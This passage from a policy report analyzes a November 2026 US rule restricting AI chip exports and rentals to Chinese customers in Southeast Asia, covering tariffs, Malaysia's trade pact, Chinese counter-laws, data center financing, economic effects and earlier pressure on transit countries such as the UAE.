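USTR (2026) concluded on November 25 that 14 economies, including four of the five countries in the chip rule, support more manufacturing capacity than a market would. Crowell & Moring's *USTR Proposes New Section 301 Tariffs On 14 Economies* (2026) gives the proposed tariff rates.

| Country | In force since July 24, 2026 | Proposed in November 2026 | What could change the proposed rate |
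|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 10% | Up to 18% | Up to 25% if the US finds its commitments unsatisfactory |
| Indonesia | 10% | Up to 18% | Up to 25% if the US finds its commitments unsatisfactory |
| Thailand | 12.5% | Up to 18% | Up to 25% if the US finds its commitments unsatisfactory |
| Singapore | 12.5% | Up to 20% | 10% if it signs a trade agreement |
| Brazil | 12.5% | Not among the 14 | The US has separate proposals on its sugar and aircraft |

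The new tariffs would not stack on the July ones, according to Kelley Drye's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Overcapacity Tariffs On 14 Of 16 Economies Investigated* (2026), so Malaysia's total under Section 301 would be 18%, not 28%. The public can comment until January 5, 2027, and a hearing starts on January 25. USTR must announce its decision by March 11, a year after it opened the investigations. A new investigation into chip smuggling could also take a year.

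Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't* reports that the proposed US tariffs exempt servers, smartphones and chips, but not clothing, furniture or frozen shrimp. If the US raised these tariffs to punish chip smuggling, the cost would fall mostly on industries unrelated to chips.

### The 40% tariff on transshipped goods

In tariff disputes, "transshipment" often means sending goods through a third country to hide their origin and pay a lower tariff, a narrower meaning than in the chip trade.

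Trump's order of July 31, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Further Modifying the Reciprocal Tariff Rates* (2025), set a 40% tariff on any article that US customs found "to have been transshipped to evade applicable duties". The order does not define "transshipped" any further. Kelley Drye (2025) explained that customs officers were to apply their existing framework, which looks at where a product last changed substantially. A Chinese chair that only gets a new label in Malaysia still counts as Chinese, while a chair that a Malaysian factory makes from Chinese wood may count as Malaysian.

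If an importer declared $100,000 worth of chairs as Malaysian when the Malaysian rate was 19%, it would have paid $19,000. If customs found that they were relabeled Chinese chairs, the importer would have owed $40,000 plus any other duties on Chinese chairs. It could also have faced a fine, which customs was not allowed to reduce.

This tariff could not have stopped the chip trade, because it applied only to goods entering the United States. A server that goes from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and then to Shanghai does not pass back through US customs. The transit hubs could still have been harmed, because Trump also told officials to publish a list every six months of countries and facilities involved in tariff evasion. The list was meant to inform government purchasing, security reviews and companies' checks on their suppliers. A free-trade zone listed because of relabeled furniture might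 also have lost legitimate electronics customers.

The 40% tariff was an amendment to the emergency tariffs and ended with them. Trump signed the order ending them, *Ending Certain Tariff Actions* (Federal Register, 2026), on the day of the Supreme Court's ruling. Customs stopped collecting the duties, including those added by amendment, on February 24, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Ending Collection of International Emergency Economic Powers Act Duties* (2026). Trump's order left other emergency measures in place, so the instruction to publish a list arguably survives. Customs can also still fine importers who lie about a product's origin.

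Transshipment came up again in the November proposals, in which USTR accused Vietnam of encouraging transshipment from other non-market economies or failing to address it, according to the National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). USTR proposed a 35% rate for Vietnam, the highest of the 14. The 2025 tariff applied to individual shipments in which customs had found evasion, while the new one would apply to every non-exempt Vietnamese product, such as clothing, even if the exporter has done nothing wrong.

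### What Malaysia promised

Trump and Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in Kuala Lumpur on October 26, 2025. The clauses below are from the American Presidency Project's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025).

| Article | Malaysia's promise | Qualification in the text |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | Match US import restrictions on third countries when the US notifies it of them on security grounds | Malaysia can agree a timeline with the US instead; the aim is to address a "shared" concern |
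| 5.2, first paragraph | "Align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" and keep its companies from undermining them | Through Malaysia's domestic regulatory process |
| 5.2, second paragraph | Cooperate on restricting its nationals' dealings with companies on the Entity List and US sanctions lists | Consistent with Malaysian law |
| 5.2, third paragraph | Explore a system for screening foreign investment for security risks | Only a promise to explore |
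| 5.3 | Act against transshipment that evades US duties, and sign an agreement on it | In accordance with Malaysian law |

For AI chips, the first paragraph of Article 5.2 matters most. The US controls on sales to China are unilateral, and Malaysia's permit rule apparently applies only when somebody suspects a link to weapons of mass destruction. To align with the US, Malaysia would probably have to require a permit for every restricted chip going to China. The text does not specify whether "in force" means on the day of signing or at any later time. If it means the day of signing, the promise would not cover the November 2026 rule.

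The Malaysian trade ministry's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) describes Article 5.2 as "merely" a statement that the two countries will cooperate, subject to Malaysian law. The ministry's answer omits the article's words about unilateral controls. In *Malaysia's Trump Tariff Deal Part II*, a commentary from a Malaysian think tank, Yin (2025) gives those words more weight and warns that the agreement could leave Malaysia less room to set its own policies. Yin's reading of Malaysia's obligations is closer to the text, though the ministry is right that Malaysia would carry them out through its own laws.

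The two sides in Malaysian politics have argued more about Article 5.1. Former trade minister Azmin Ali called it the "most damaging clause", saying Malaysia would have to copy American bans on Chinese or Russian imports. According to The Nation's *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed 'act of surrender' amid sovereignty concerns*, Zafrul Aziz, the minister at the time, replied that Malaysia has to act only on shared concerns and only if necessary. Article 5.1 is about imports, so neither argument settles the chip question.

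If one country thinks the other has broken the agreement, Article 7.4 allows it to review the terms and act under its own laws. It should first seek consultations "when practicable". The main text provides for no arbitration panel and sets no limit on new tariffs. Either side can leave with 180 days' notice. The US "may" take Malaysia's cooperation into account when applying export controls. Similarly, under the November rule, BIS officials consider how closely a buyer's government works with them when they review a license.

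The agreement is not in force. It takes effect 60 days after both governments confirm that they have finished their legal procedures, and Malaysia has not ratified it. In July Johari said that the government would assess it and consult members of parliament before deciding, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026). The delay did not obviously hurt Malaysia's trade with the US, which rose 10.1% in the first four months of 2026.

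### How an unratified promise can raise a tariff

USTR has reserved the 25% rate in case it finds the outcome of consultations and Malaysia's commitments under the agreement unsatisfactory, according to Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'*. Those commitments include export controls, so USTR could raise the tariff partly over chips, even though the investigation was about factories.

In 2024 Malaysia exported goods worth 198.65 billion ringgit to the US, or about 142 billion without chips. On the non-chip exports, the difference between an 18% and a 25% tariff would be roughly 10 billion ringgit ($2.5 billion) a year. The real cost would be well below this because servers and many other products are exempt, and American importers would absorb part of it.

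USTR would take a legal risk if it openly cited chip smuggling as its reason for raising the tariff rate, since importers could argue in court that smuggling has nothing to do with excess capacity. It could instead raise the rate without mentioning chips, leaving Malaysian officials to guess how much the chip dispute had mattered.

Malaysia is relying on the same unratified agreement for its defense. Johari argues that Malaysia was promised a 19% rate as one of the first countries to sign, and that all the new tariffs together must not exceed this. He was speaking at a ceremony for a Malaysian assembly plant of the Chinese carmaker BYD, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia to seek 19% tariff ceiling in US talks until Q1 2027*. VietnamPlus' *Malaysia steps up tariff talks with US to cap duties at 19%* reports that economist Geoffrey Williams thinks Malaysia has weakened its position by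 retreating from trade liberalization since the Supreme Court ruling.

Cambodia signed its own agreement with Trump on the same day as Malaysia and also promised to cooperate on export controls. Malaysia's ministry says Cambodia got easier commercial terms because it is a poorer country, though Malaysia did not have to abolish import duties on all American goods. Both countries now face a 10% tariff, with up to 18% proposed and up to 25% possible if the US is dissatisfied. Signing did not help Cambodia under the chip rule, as BIS still counts Cambodian customers together with Chinese ones towards the 12 million TPP limit.

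Singapore has had a free trade agreement with the US since 2004 but has not signed one of the new agreements. Signing one could cut its proposed tariff from 20% to 10%. If Washington asked for the export-control clause in Malaysia's agreement, Singapore would have to give up its policy of not enforcing other countries' controls.

### China's laws against foreign restrictions

A Malaysian company that follows the American rule could be sued or sanctioned in China. Article 12 of China's 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law bars organizations and individuals from carrying out, or helping to carry out, discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and organizations. A Chinese company that suffers losses as a result can sue in a Chinese court. Officials can also forbid Chinese companies to deal with anyone who takes part in such measures, and freeze that party's assets in China.

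China's commerce ministry also issued rules in January 2021 against foreign laws that stop Chinese companies from doing normal business with a third country. It can order people not to comply with such a law. The November rule fits this description well, since it limits what a Malaysian data center may sell to a Chinese customer. The ministry also keeps an "unreliable entity list" of foreign companies, which it can bar from trading with or investing in China. It can list a company for cutting off a Chinese business partner in violation of normal market principles. These laws are all in force, but China does not appear to have used them against a data center in Southeast Asia.

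In April 2025 China's commerce ministry said it would take countermeasures against any country that made a trade deal with the US at China's expense. A month later, after BIS warned companies worldwide about using Huawei's AI chips, the ministry said anyone helping to enforce the American measures might be breaking the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. Both warnings applied to Singapore and Malaysia, though neither was limited to one country. In November 2025 Chinese officials told Malaysia they had "grave concerns" about its agreement with the US and asked it to consider its long-term interests. China also objected to the US tariffs of July 2026, according to AP's *US tariff hikes linked to claims of foreign forced labor* (2026).

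Singapore tries to avoid taking a side by treating the issue as one of company conduct. On November 17 its ministries said they do not condone companies using their links to Singapore to evade other countries' laws, including export controls, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to 'carefully' study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. The wording does not mention the US, so Singapore could apply it to Chinese export controls too.

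China has considerable economic leverage. It is Malaysia's largest trading partner and among its largest foreign investors, although the US buys more of Malaysia's exports. China also dominates the processing of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. In 2025 it began requiring export licenses for several of them. That October it announced a rule for foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, which works much like the American rule on foreign-made chips. China suspended the October rule under its truce with Washington, which now runs until January 10, 2027. If the rule returned, a Malaysian electronics factory could need Chinese permission to export a product to a third country.

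Malaysia has rare earth deposits and bans the export of unprocessed ore because it wants to build a processing industry. Much of the best processing technology is Chinese, and China restricts its export. A Malaysian minister said in 2025 that President Xi Jinping had offered technical help, provided that China's partners were state-linked companies. Beijing could withdraw that offer without announcing any sanction.

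China also has reasons to hold back. Chinese companies have factories in Malaysia and still need computing power there, and punishing Malaysia publicly could push it closer to Washington. Beijing can also take its complaints about chips directly to the US. BIS published its rule days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen. Any bargain between the US and China could change the rules for data centers in Malaysia without the Malaysian government taking part in the talks.

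### The choice for a data center in Johor

The Malaysian-owned data center in Johor from the earlier example has 2,000 H100s and has rented 900 of them to an AI developer in Hangzhou since before November. Suppose it borrowed from both an international bank and a Chinese bank. The data center has until February 17, 2027 to get a US license for the rental or bring it under the limit.

| Option | Main risk from the American side | Main risk from the Chinese side |
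|---|---|---|
| Apply for a license to keep renting out 900 chips | BIS may refuse, or not answer in time | The developer may not want to disclose its owners and users |
| Cut the rental to 757 chips | Little, if the count is right | Loses 16% of the rent; the developer may sue |
| End the contract | Little | Loses all of the rent; the developer is more likely to sue |
| Change nothing | May lose access to chips, parts and support | Little |

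Applying for a license offends no one at first, because the operator has not refused to serve its customer. But BIS expects details of the developer's owners, which the developer may be reluctant to give to a US agency. Chinese law also forbids organizations in China from giving data stored there to foreign law enforcement bodies without approval. It is debatable whether a licensing office counts as a law enforcement body, and a cautious developer might refuse.

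Cutting the rental to 757 chips is probably the cheapest way to comply. The risk from a lawsuit depends largely on what the operator owns in China. A plaintiff who wins in a Chinese court could have a conglomerate's factory in Guangdong seized, but might struggle to collect from a company with no assets in the country. The risk also depends on how the operator explains the cut. If the contract lets it reduce capacity with notice, it can rely on that clause without mentioning the American rule.

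The two banks' interests are less opposed than their nationalities suggest. International loan contracts commonly require the borrower to obey sanctions and export laws, so an operator that ignored BIS might have to repay early. The Chinese bank may dislike seeing a Chinese customer lose chips, but it also wants its money back, and an operator that can't get spare parts for its data center is a credit risk. The Chinese bank also has reason to be careful because the US has just blacklisted Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary that reportedly lent to Megaspeed's Malaysian business.

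Operators will find it harder to get new loans than to keep existing ones. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told The Straits Times that projects that rely heavily on Chinese customers, or have no clear way to comply with US rules, could struggle to find funding. Some operators have also reserved large amounts of electricity for future Chinese clients and would owe a penalty if they did not use it, according to a former project manager. For these operators, dropping Chinese customers would cost more than the lost rent.

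Malaysia's government has told operators that use advanced chips to follow the American rule. The Johor company now has a better answer for the developer, because it can say it is following its own government, though the developer's lawyers could reply that no Malaysian law required it to. Beijing would have more reason to complain to Kuala Lumpur than to a single data center. Most operators will probably deal with the American rule first, also because its deadline is fixed, while Chinese officials decide case by case whether to act.

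## What a cut-off does to the host economy

The November rule applies to companies that sell, buy or rent out AI chips, but its costs can spread to the rest of the economy. A cloud company without a license gets no servers, so the building meant for them stays empty, lenders hold back their money, and builders and power companies lose orders. If enough projects stall, the country invests less and its economy grows more slowly. A cut-off is this loss of access to chips, markets or finance, and cautious suppliers and banks can cause one as easily as the law can.

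By early December 2026 the rule had been in force for only about two weeks. It had already affected shipments, share prices and loans, but empty data halls, canceled building contracts and lower investment were still forecasts.

### The shipment halt

On November 26 the Financial Times reported, in an article CNA reprinted, that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Three people told the newspaper that Dell and Supermicro then informed buyers there that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. Nvidia declined to comment. The next day, Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, could not confirm the halt, according to AFP's *US says Singapore can shape standard for 'trusted AI data centres'*.

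For most local buyers, the halt may be no more than the rule requires, since their suppliers now need licenses. Nvidia would be going beyond the rule only if it were also withholding servers from American companies such as Microsoft, which need no license in the four countries. The Financial Times did not report whether it was. Brazil, the fifth country covered by the rule, was not part of the reported halt.

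Buyers also complain that they don't know how to get a license. An executive at a cloud provider told the Financial Times that there was "no guidance on execution" during the 90-day period. BIS has handled export license applications for decades, so buyers are probably unsure what to put in one, such as how to add up the computing power that several Chinese customers rent.

No company or government had announced by December 4 that shipments had resumed. Cloud companies were still trying to get licenses early that month, Reuters reported in The Business Times' *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny*. Nvidia has since announced that it will require cloud providers outside the US that specialize in renting out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for checking the identity and location of its hardware, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking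 For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. This might help the companies seeking licenses, and BIS could use the results in its audits.

The software could reassure officials who fear that servers in Johor will end up in Shanghai. It would do less for a data center with Chinese customers, since a server's location does not show who is renting it. So far, it covers only a little over 100,000 GPUs. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told reporters on December 1 that "trustworthy entities" would keep their access to American technology, but he did not say how a company could qualify.

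### Share prices

Investors reacted before the rule took effect. On November 17, shares in MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, two Malaysian companies that build infrastructure for data centers, fell nearly 20%, according to Latiff and Kok of Reuters. YTL Power, Nvidia's partner in Johor, lost nearly 10%. The selling spread to companies that make circuit boards, cooling systems and power equipment in Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and China. Delta Electronics of Taiwan and Furukawa Electric of Japan both lost more than 5%.

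Malaysian shares fell again after news of the shipment halt. YTL Power was down 10.4% late on November 26, according to The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips*, bringing its two-day fall to about 15%. MN Holdings lost about 17% that day. YTL Power was also dealing with press claims, which it called "completely untrue", that Megaspeed ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at its Johor site.

A lower share price reflects investors' expectations of lost business. It does not by itself stop construction, but it can make it harder for companies to raise money. MyDCD, a recently listed Malaysian data center engineering firm, was trading about 15% below its offer price. DayOne, a data center company whose biggest customer is ByteDance, has put its plans for a US listing on hold, according to a Bloomberg article in NDTV, *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs*.

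### The lenders

Data center companies in Asia often secured their loans with customer contracts, and sometimes with the chips themselves, according to The Business Times' *‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’*. Banks worry because one decision in Washington can damage both kinds of collateral. If BIS refuses a license, a Chinese customer may leave and stop paying rent. The lender could seize the chips, but they might be hard to sell because a non-American buyer in Malaysia would need a license to take them.

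Bloomberg and Reuters have named six loans that lenders are delaying or questioning:

| Borrower and site | Loan | Chinese customer | Reported reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres, Malaysia | $6.6 billion | ByteDance | Some lenders delayed their decision to do more checks |
| Zankore, Indonesia | Up to $3.1 billion | None named | Signed in September, but not drawn |
| PaleBlueDot, South Korea | About $600 million | Xiaohongshu | Lenders asked whether the site needs a license |
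| Aolani, Singapore-based | $480 million | ByteDance | Several banks were reassessing it |
| Digital Halo, Malaysia | $372 million | Alibaba | One bank declined, and others asked more questions |
| GMI Cloud, Thailand | $300 million | Tencent | At least one fund declined |

These loans total about $11.5 billion, but most of that money is on hold rather than lost. Some borrowers may get it on stricter terms. *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026), for example, reports that Citigroup and JPMorgan have added conditions on US chip exports to a loan for Bridge. A lawyer in Singapore told Reuters that banks may ask borrowers to show a US license before they can draw money for chips.

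The Aolani case has gone furthest. Aolani, a cloud company, planned to lease advanced computing power to ByteDance. The Financial Times reported that some bankers who had agreed to finance the project had stopped issuing about $500 million of credit, and that ByteDance might drop the deal. Bloomberg reported that several banks were reassessing a $480 million loan, probably the same financing at an earlier stage. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and neither Aolani nor ByteDance commented.

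Zankore is more worrying for a host government, because it shows that a project can lose time over the country it is in, even when Nvidia is a partner and no one has named a Chinese customer. The Indonesian telecom company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison is developing it with Nokia and Nvidia, but lenders are asking whether the chips can lawfully go to Indonesia at all, and efforts to spread the loan among more banks have stalled.

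PaleBlueDot is based in California, and its site would be in South Korea, which is not one of the five countries. The 12 million TPP limit may still apply because the site would serve Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company.

Several banks are reviewing their existing loans to data centers. Citigroup and Standard Chartered have asked clients who uses their chips, and Malaysia's largest bank has begun a similar review, according to The Business Times' *Maybank reviews portfolio as chip curbs hit data centres*. United Overseas Bank of Singapore wants to pass on some of the risk of about $1 billion of loans, including data center loans, by paying investors to cover part of any losses. People who described the deal said the news was slowing it.

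The banking system as a whole looks less exposed than individual projects. Natixis counts $48 billion in syndicated loans (loans shared by several banks) to Southeast Asian data centers since 2023, of which only $3.6 billion went to projects with Chinese owners and tenants. The $3.6 billion is probably a low estimate, because Bridge alone is seeking nearly twice as much and has ByteDance as a customer. Regional banks are the second-largest source of money for China-linked projects after Chinese banks, so Malaysian and Singaporean lenders would share any losses.

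The credit rating agency Fitch expects the cloud companies that buy the chips to come under the most pressure because they need to keep expensive processors busy, according to a Reuters report summarized in newmoney's *Data centers στην Ασία*. The owners of the buildings are in a stronger position because they can take another tenant, and a building does not become obsolete in a few years.

### Six months of delay on $500 million of servers

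Suppose a cloud company in Johor borrows $500 million at 8% a year to buy servers, and getting a license takes six months. The prices in this example, including the interest rate, are assumptions.

Interest = $500 million × 8% × 6/12 = $20 million

At 12% the interest would be $30 million. At the price in the Lui case, the loan would pay for about 1,770 servers, which need about 18 megawatts of power. If the company has already rented the space at $130 per kilowatt a month, it would pay another $14 million for the empty hall.

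The servers also lose value during the wait. If their price falls by a fifth each year, six months takes $50 million off the lender's collateral. Meanwhile no rent comes in. A loan repaid in equal monthly installments over four years needs about $12.2 million a month, or $73 million over the six months, including interest. A company with other customers might cover that for a while, but one that bought the servers for a single Chinese client probably could not.

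The delay costs much less if the company has not yet drawn the loan, which is closer to Zankore's position. Banks usually charge a small fee on money they have promised but not paid out, and at 1% a year this would be $2.5 million. But two people told Reuters that lenders may prefer to cancel an undrawn loan if the borrower fails to get a license, and the company would then have to start again.

Most of the interest would not be a loss to Malaysia as a whole, because the cloud company pays it to its lenders, some of which are Malaysian banks. The host economy loses when contractors, engineers and power companies have less work.

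### Buildings, builders and power companies

A data center takes a year or more to build, and the servers go in last. A halt in deliveries of a few weeks therefore leaves very few buildings empty, and it first affects those that were about to install servers. Samuel Tan, the Johor property consultant, warned in The Business Times that planned and half-built sites could be delayed if hardware deliveries stop.

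Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, warned that new projects may be unable to finish construction without US approval for advanced chips, according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*. She expected less trouble for data centers that already offer AI services. Those with large Chinese customers could still have trouble by February 17, when they need a license to keep renting out more than the limit.

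The most pessimistic forecast comes from a Shanghai-based source who used to manage a data center project in Malaysia. He told The Straits Times that up to half of the capacity companies have signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". He also said that operators had reserved half of their future electricity for Chinese clients, so he seems to assume that all those clients will leave and nobody will replace them. His estimate is an upper limit more than a likely result, because Chinese companies can still rent small amounts of computing power and other customers may take some of the space.

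Malaysian builders had a record year before the rule, with 18.2 billion ringgit ($4.4 billion) of data center construction contracts in 2026. Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, expects little harm to the builders it follows because most of their clients are American cloud companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Before the news of the shipment halt, an analyst at RHB, another Malaysian bank, expected chip orders for sites under construction to remain largely intact for six to twelve months. The halt puts that forecast in doubt for sites without American customers. Neither bank cited a canceled contract.

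Power companies are exposed because they have to build lines and substations before the demand arrives. Kenanga estimates that Malaysian projects with a secured electricity supply total 12.3 gigawatts. If a customer never uses its share, a contract penalty may repay some of the cost, but the grid still has equipment it doesn't need yet. Investors seem to expect more trouble for MN Holdings, a power engineering contractor that depends on new projects, than for the national electricity company, Tenaga, whose shares Morgan Stanley recommends buying.

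### How much each country has at stake

Malaysia has the most to lose from a cut-off. Its government approved 385.7 billion ringgit (about $92 billion) of data center investment between 2021 and the first half of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026). Data center and cloud projects made up 35.2% of the investment the government approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit across 86 projects.

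An approval permits a company to invest, but the company may spend the money over many years or not at all. Malaysia's approvals are worth far more than its construction contracts, partly because much of the approved money is for imported servers.

| Country | Size of the industry | Built or planned | China-linked share of operating capacity (Natixis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | $92 billion approved, 2021 to mid-2026 | 55 of 117 data centers operating | Above 45% |
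| Thailand | $22.6 billion of investment by February 2026 | More than 60 operating, about 30 being built | Above 45% |
| Singapore | Few of the chips billed there arrive | Mostly existing sites | About 15% |
| Indonesia | Market worth $2.81 billion in 2025 | Several large projects planned | No separate figure |

The Thai figures come from different counts. Latiff and Kok give 42 data centers with 3,400 megawatts of computing load as of February. Many of these must not have been running yet, since the country had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centers in operation. In May Thailand's investment board approved three more projects worth 913 billion baht, more than the 750 billion baht the whole industry had attracted by February. Most of Thailand's investment is therefore still to come, which limits the damage a cut-off would do to existing businesses but makes it easier for investors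 to leave.

In Indonesia, the Zankore loan is larger than the 2025 value of the whole data center market. One figure is the cost of a single project and the other is a market's annual value, but they suggest how much a few large projects matter there. Singapore has more to lose as a financial center and regional headquarters than as a place for servers. Analysts have given Brazil little attention. The forecasts from Natixis, CIMB and Morgan Stanley all deal with Southeast Asia, though Brazil's buyers need the same licenses.

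Estimates of Malaysia's dependence on Chinese customers differ because some are based on the number of companies and others on data center capacity. The central bank's governor, Abdul Rasheed Ghaffour, said China accounts for only 13% of about 120 companies in the data center business, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia says growth stronger than expected but AI risks loom*. Analysts link 30% to 45% of capacity to Chinese demand. Both figures can be right because a Malaysian- or American-owned data center can have ByteDance as its main tenant. The governor's figure understates the risk because the tenant matters as well as the owner for a license under the new rule.

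### Growth and exports

The effect on national growth looks small. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that Malaysia's growth in 2027 could be 0.19 percentage points lower in its worst case, in which data center operations are disrupted for six months and a quarter of the capacity under construction is postponed (The Straits Times, *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*). Morgan Stanley expects a loss of about 0.2 points in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand in 2027 and 2028 (Bloomberg, *Morgan Stanley Sees Asean Stock Opportunity Despite US Chip Curb*, 2026). It also cut its forecast of the region's data center capacity by 15%.

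Malaysia's economy is worth roughly 2 trillion ringgit a year, so 0.19 points is about 3.8 billion ringgit, or $0.9 billion. This seems small beside $92 billion of approved investment, mainly because gross domestic product counts only what a country produces. If a company brings $500 million of servers into Johor, investment and imports both rise by $500 million and cancel out. Malaysia gains from the building work, electricity, wages and later the rent from foreign customers. If the servers don't come, it loses those gains, but not the price of the servers.

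Other forecasters still expected good growth after reading the rule. Maybank predicts that growth will slow from 5.3% in 2026 to 4.9% in 2027, partly because of the rule, according to Xinhua's *Economists see resilient growth outlook for Malaysia* (2026). BMI, a research company, raised its 2027 forecast from 4.5% to 4.8%, mainly because of strong demand for AI-related exports. Both forecasts and CIMB's worst case came out on about November 19, a week before the news of the shipment halt. However, CIMB's worst case assumes six months of disruption, which is already worse than a few weeks without servers.

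The rule restricts servers entering Malaysia, so it does not directly limit exports of the electronics that Malaysian factories test, package and assemble for customers abroad. Record exports of AI-related products contributed to the economy's 5.5% growth in the third quarter, and orders for them were still solid in November. Construction is more exposed because data center projects drove much of its 6% growth in the third quarter.

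Johor has most of the big sites, so its contractors, landlords and electricians could lose far more than the national figure of 0.2%. The forecasts also leave out the possibility that the US will penalize a country's other exports, which would cost Malaysia much more than a slowdown in data centers.

### Who gains

American cloud companies gain most directly because of their exemption. They can keep expanding in Johor while Malaysian rivals wait for licenses, and some of the rivals' customers may move to them. The exemption does not help them win large Chinese customers.

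Some local companies escape the losses. A Malaysian landlord can rent a data hall to Microsoft while a Malaysian cloud company waits for its servers, and YTL Power does both kinds of business. Kenanga therefore expects demand to shift towards American customers and operators without links to China. Morgan Stanley thinks American cloud companies could bring roughly 20 gigawatts of demand to Asia by 2030, and recommends Thailand's Gulf Development and Singapore's Keppel as likely suppliers of power and buildings.

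American demand may not be enough to replace Chinese demand in Malaysia soon. Kenanga assumes that American companies could move 36% of their planned overseas data center capacity home, and estimates that this would affect about 10% of Malaysia's projects. These figures imply that American companies account for roughly 28% of the projects. If Chinese demand is 30% to 45% of the total, American companies would have to more than double their plans to replace it.

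President Trump has also threatened those plans. On November 20 he told reporters that he would put "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers in other countries (Mollman 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He gave no rate or date and admitted that he had not yet told his own officials. Kenanga expects more clarity in 2027 and doubts that American companies would leave completely, because some customers need servers nearby and the US is short of power. But the November rule leaves Malaysia more dependent on American companies, which could now be taxed for building there.

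Chinese chipmakers may gain too. Shares in SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, rose 7% on November 17 while Alibaba lost 5% and Tencent 3%. Investors seem to have expected Chinese technology companies to have less computing power in the short term and to buy more Chinese chips later.

### What the governments say

Malaysian ministers say the country's projects are on track, mainly because the big American cloud companies are exempt. The exemption is real, but it covers only part of the industry. The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, added that data centers also do ordinary cloud work that needs no advanced chips. On December 1 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, urged operators to go ahead because only the most advanced chips were affected, according to the Hindustan Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

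Johari's advice is reasonable for a data center that stores files or runs online shops, but it is little use to a company that has designed its building, power supply and loan around Nvidia's newest racks. The central bank was more cautious than the ministers and said on November 18 that it was too early to know the effect. Kirida said the Thai government would have to talk to Washington "to make sure that the chips are coming".

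### Other explanations for the fall

The rule may be getting the blame for some losses it did not cause, because it arrived at a bad time for AI investment. AI shares were already falling, which had made some lenders nervous, and Nvidia had just lost its chief executive. Investors had also begun to ask whether Malaysia was building more data centers than it could fill. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) describes an industry that already faced questions over financing and returns.

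A general fall in AI shares does not explain the pattern on November 17 very well. SMIC rose that day while companies that serve or supply data centers in Southeast Asia fell, as one would expect if investors were reacting to the rule. On November 26 YTL Power lost a tenth of its value while Malaysia's main share index gained over 1.2%. That rules out a slump across the Malaysian market, but not a fall in AI shares. Hong Leong Investment Bank blamed volatile American technology stocks as well as the chip rule in a note that week.

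The crisis at Nvidia fits the dates of the falls in Malaysian shares less well. The board reinstated Jensen Huang on November 23, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries*. His return briefly lifted AI shares, but bankers were still worried about the legal risk of their loans, and Malaysian shares fell for the second time three days later.

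Concerns that Malaysia is building too many data centers deserve more weight. Malaysia approved 95.8 billion ringgit of data center and cloud investment in the first half of 2026, nearly 44% of all approvals. Subtracting this from the nine-month figures leaves 27.7 billion ringgit for the third quarter, or about 21% of that quarter's approvals. The third-quarter amount was about 40% below the first-half quarterly average, and the drop came before anyone in Malaysia had seen the rule. One or two large projects can move these figures sharply, so a single quarter is weak evidence of a lasting decline.

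Lenders also became more careful in the two months before the rule, asking for higher upfront payments and large termination fees on chip loans involving Chinese customers. A proposed condition in the GMI Cloud loan would make the company repay everything early if the US put Tencent on a list of restricted companies. Ben Kostrzewa, a trade lawyer, told Bloomberg that a pause could be useful because the market had been "frothy". Lending had not fallen, however. Data center borrowers in Asia-Pacific had raised $36.9 billion by December 2, up 45% on 2025.

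If an oversupply of data centers were the main cause of the credit delays, lenders should also be holding back from projects with American or Australian tenants. Most of the delayed loans that Bloomberg and Reuters have named involve ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent or another Chinese customer, and the bankers' questions are about licenses. This suggests that the rule is the main cause. It is harder to say why DayOne has postponed its listing, since a company that depends on ByteDance would have had trouble selling shares in November because of either the rule or an oversupply. Analysts at S&P Global Ratings think lenders would remain cautious even if the US withdrew the rule, because they have seen how quickly a decision in Washington can affect a project in Johor.

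## What earlier pressure on transit countries achieved

The November 2026 rule is partly meant to frighten governments into stopping diversion themselves. The United States has tried this before, most openly with the United Arab Emirates in 2007. It also pressed Malaysia over nuclear smuggling after 2003, and in 2010 Congress wrote a similar threat into its sanctions on Iran. Since 2022 the US and the European Union have tried to keep restricted goods from reaching Russia through its neighbors and trading partners.

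### The United Arab Emirates, 2007

Dubai, the Emirates' main trading center, was a well-known route for restricted goods long before AI chips. The *United Arab Emirates Transshipment Chronology* from the Wisconsin Project, an American group that campaigns for export controls, lists diversions starting in 1982. That year a West German dealer sent heavy water, which some nuclear reactors need, from China through Dubai to India and Argentina. Later cases involved aircraft parts, laboratory equipment and computers for Iran. The dispute with Washington became serious when American circuits sold to an Emirati trading company turned up in roadside bombs in Iraq, according to the Indian news site Rediff.

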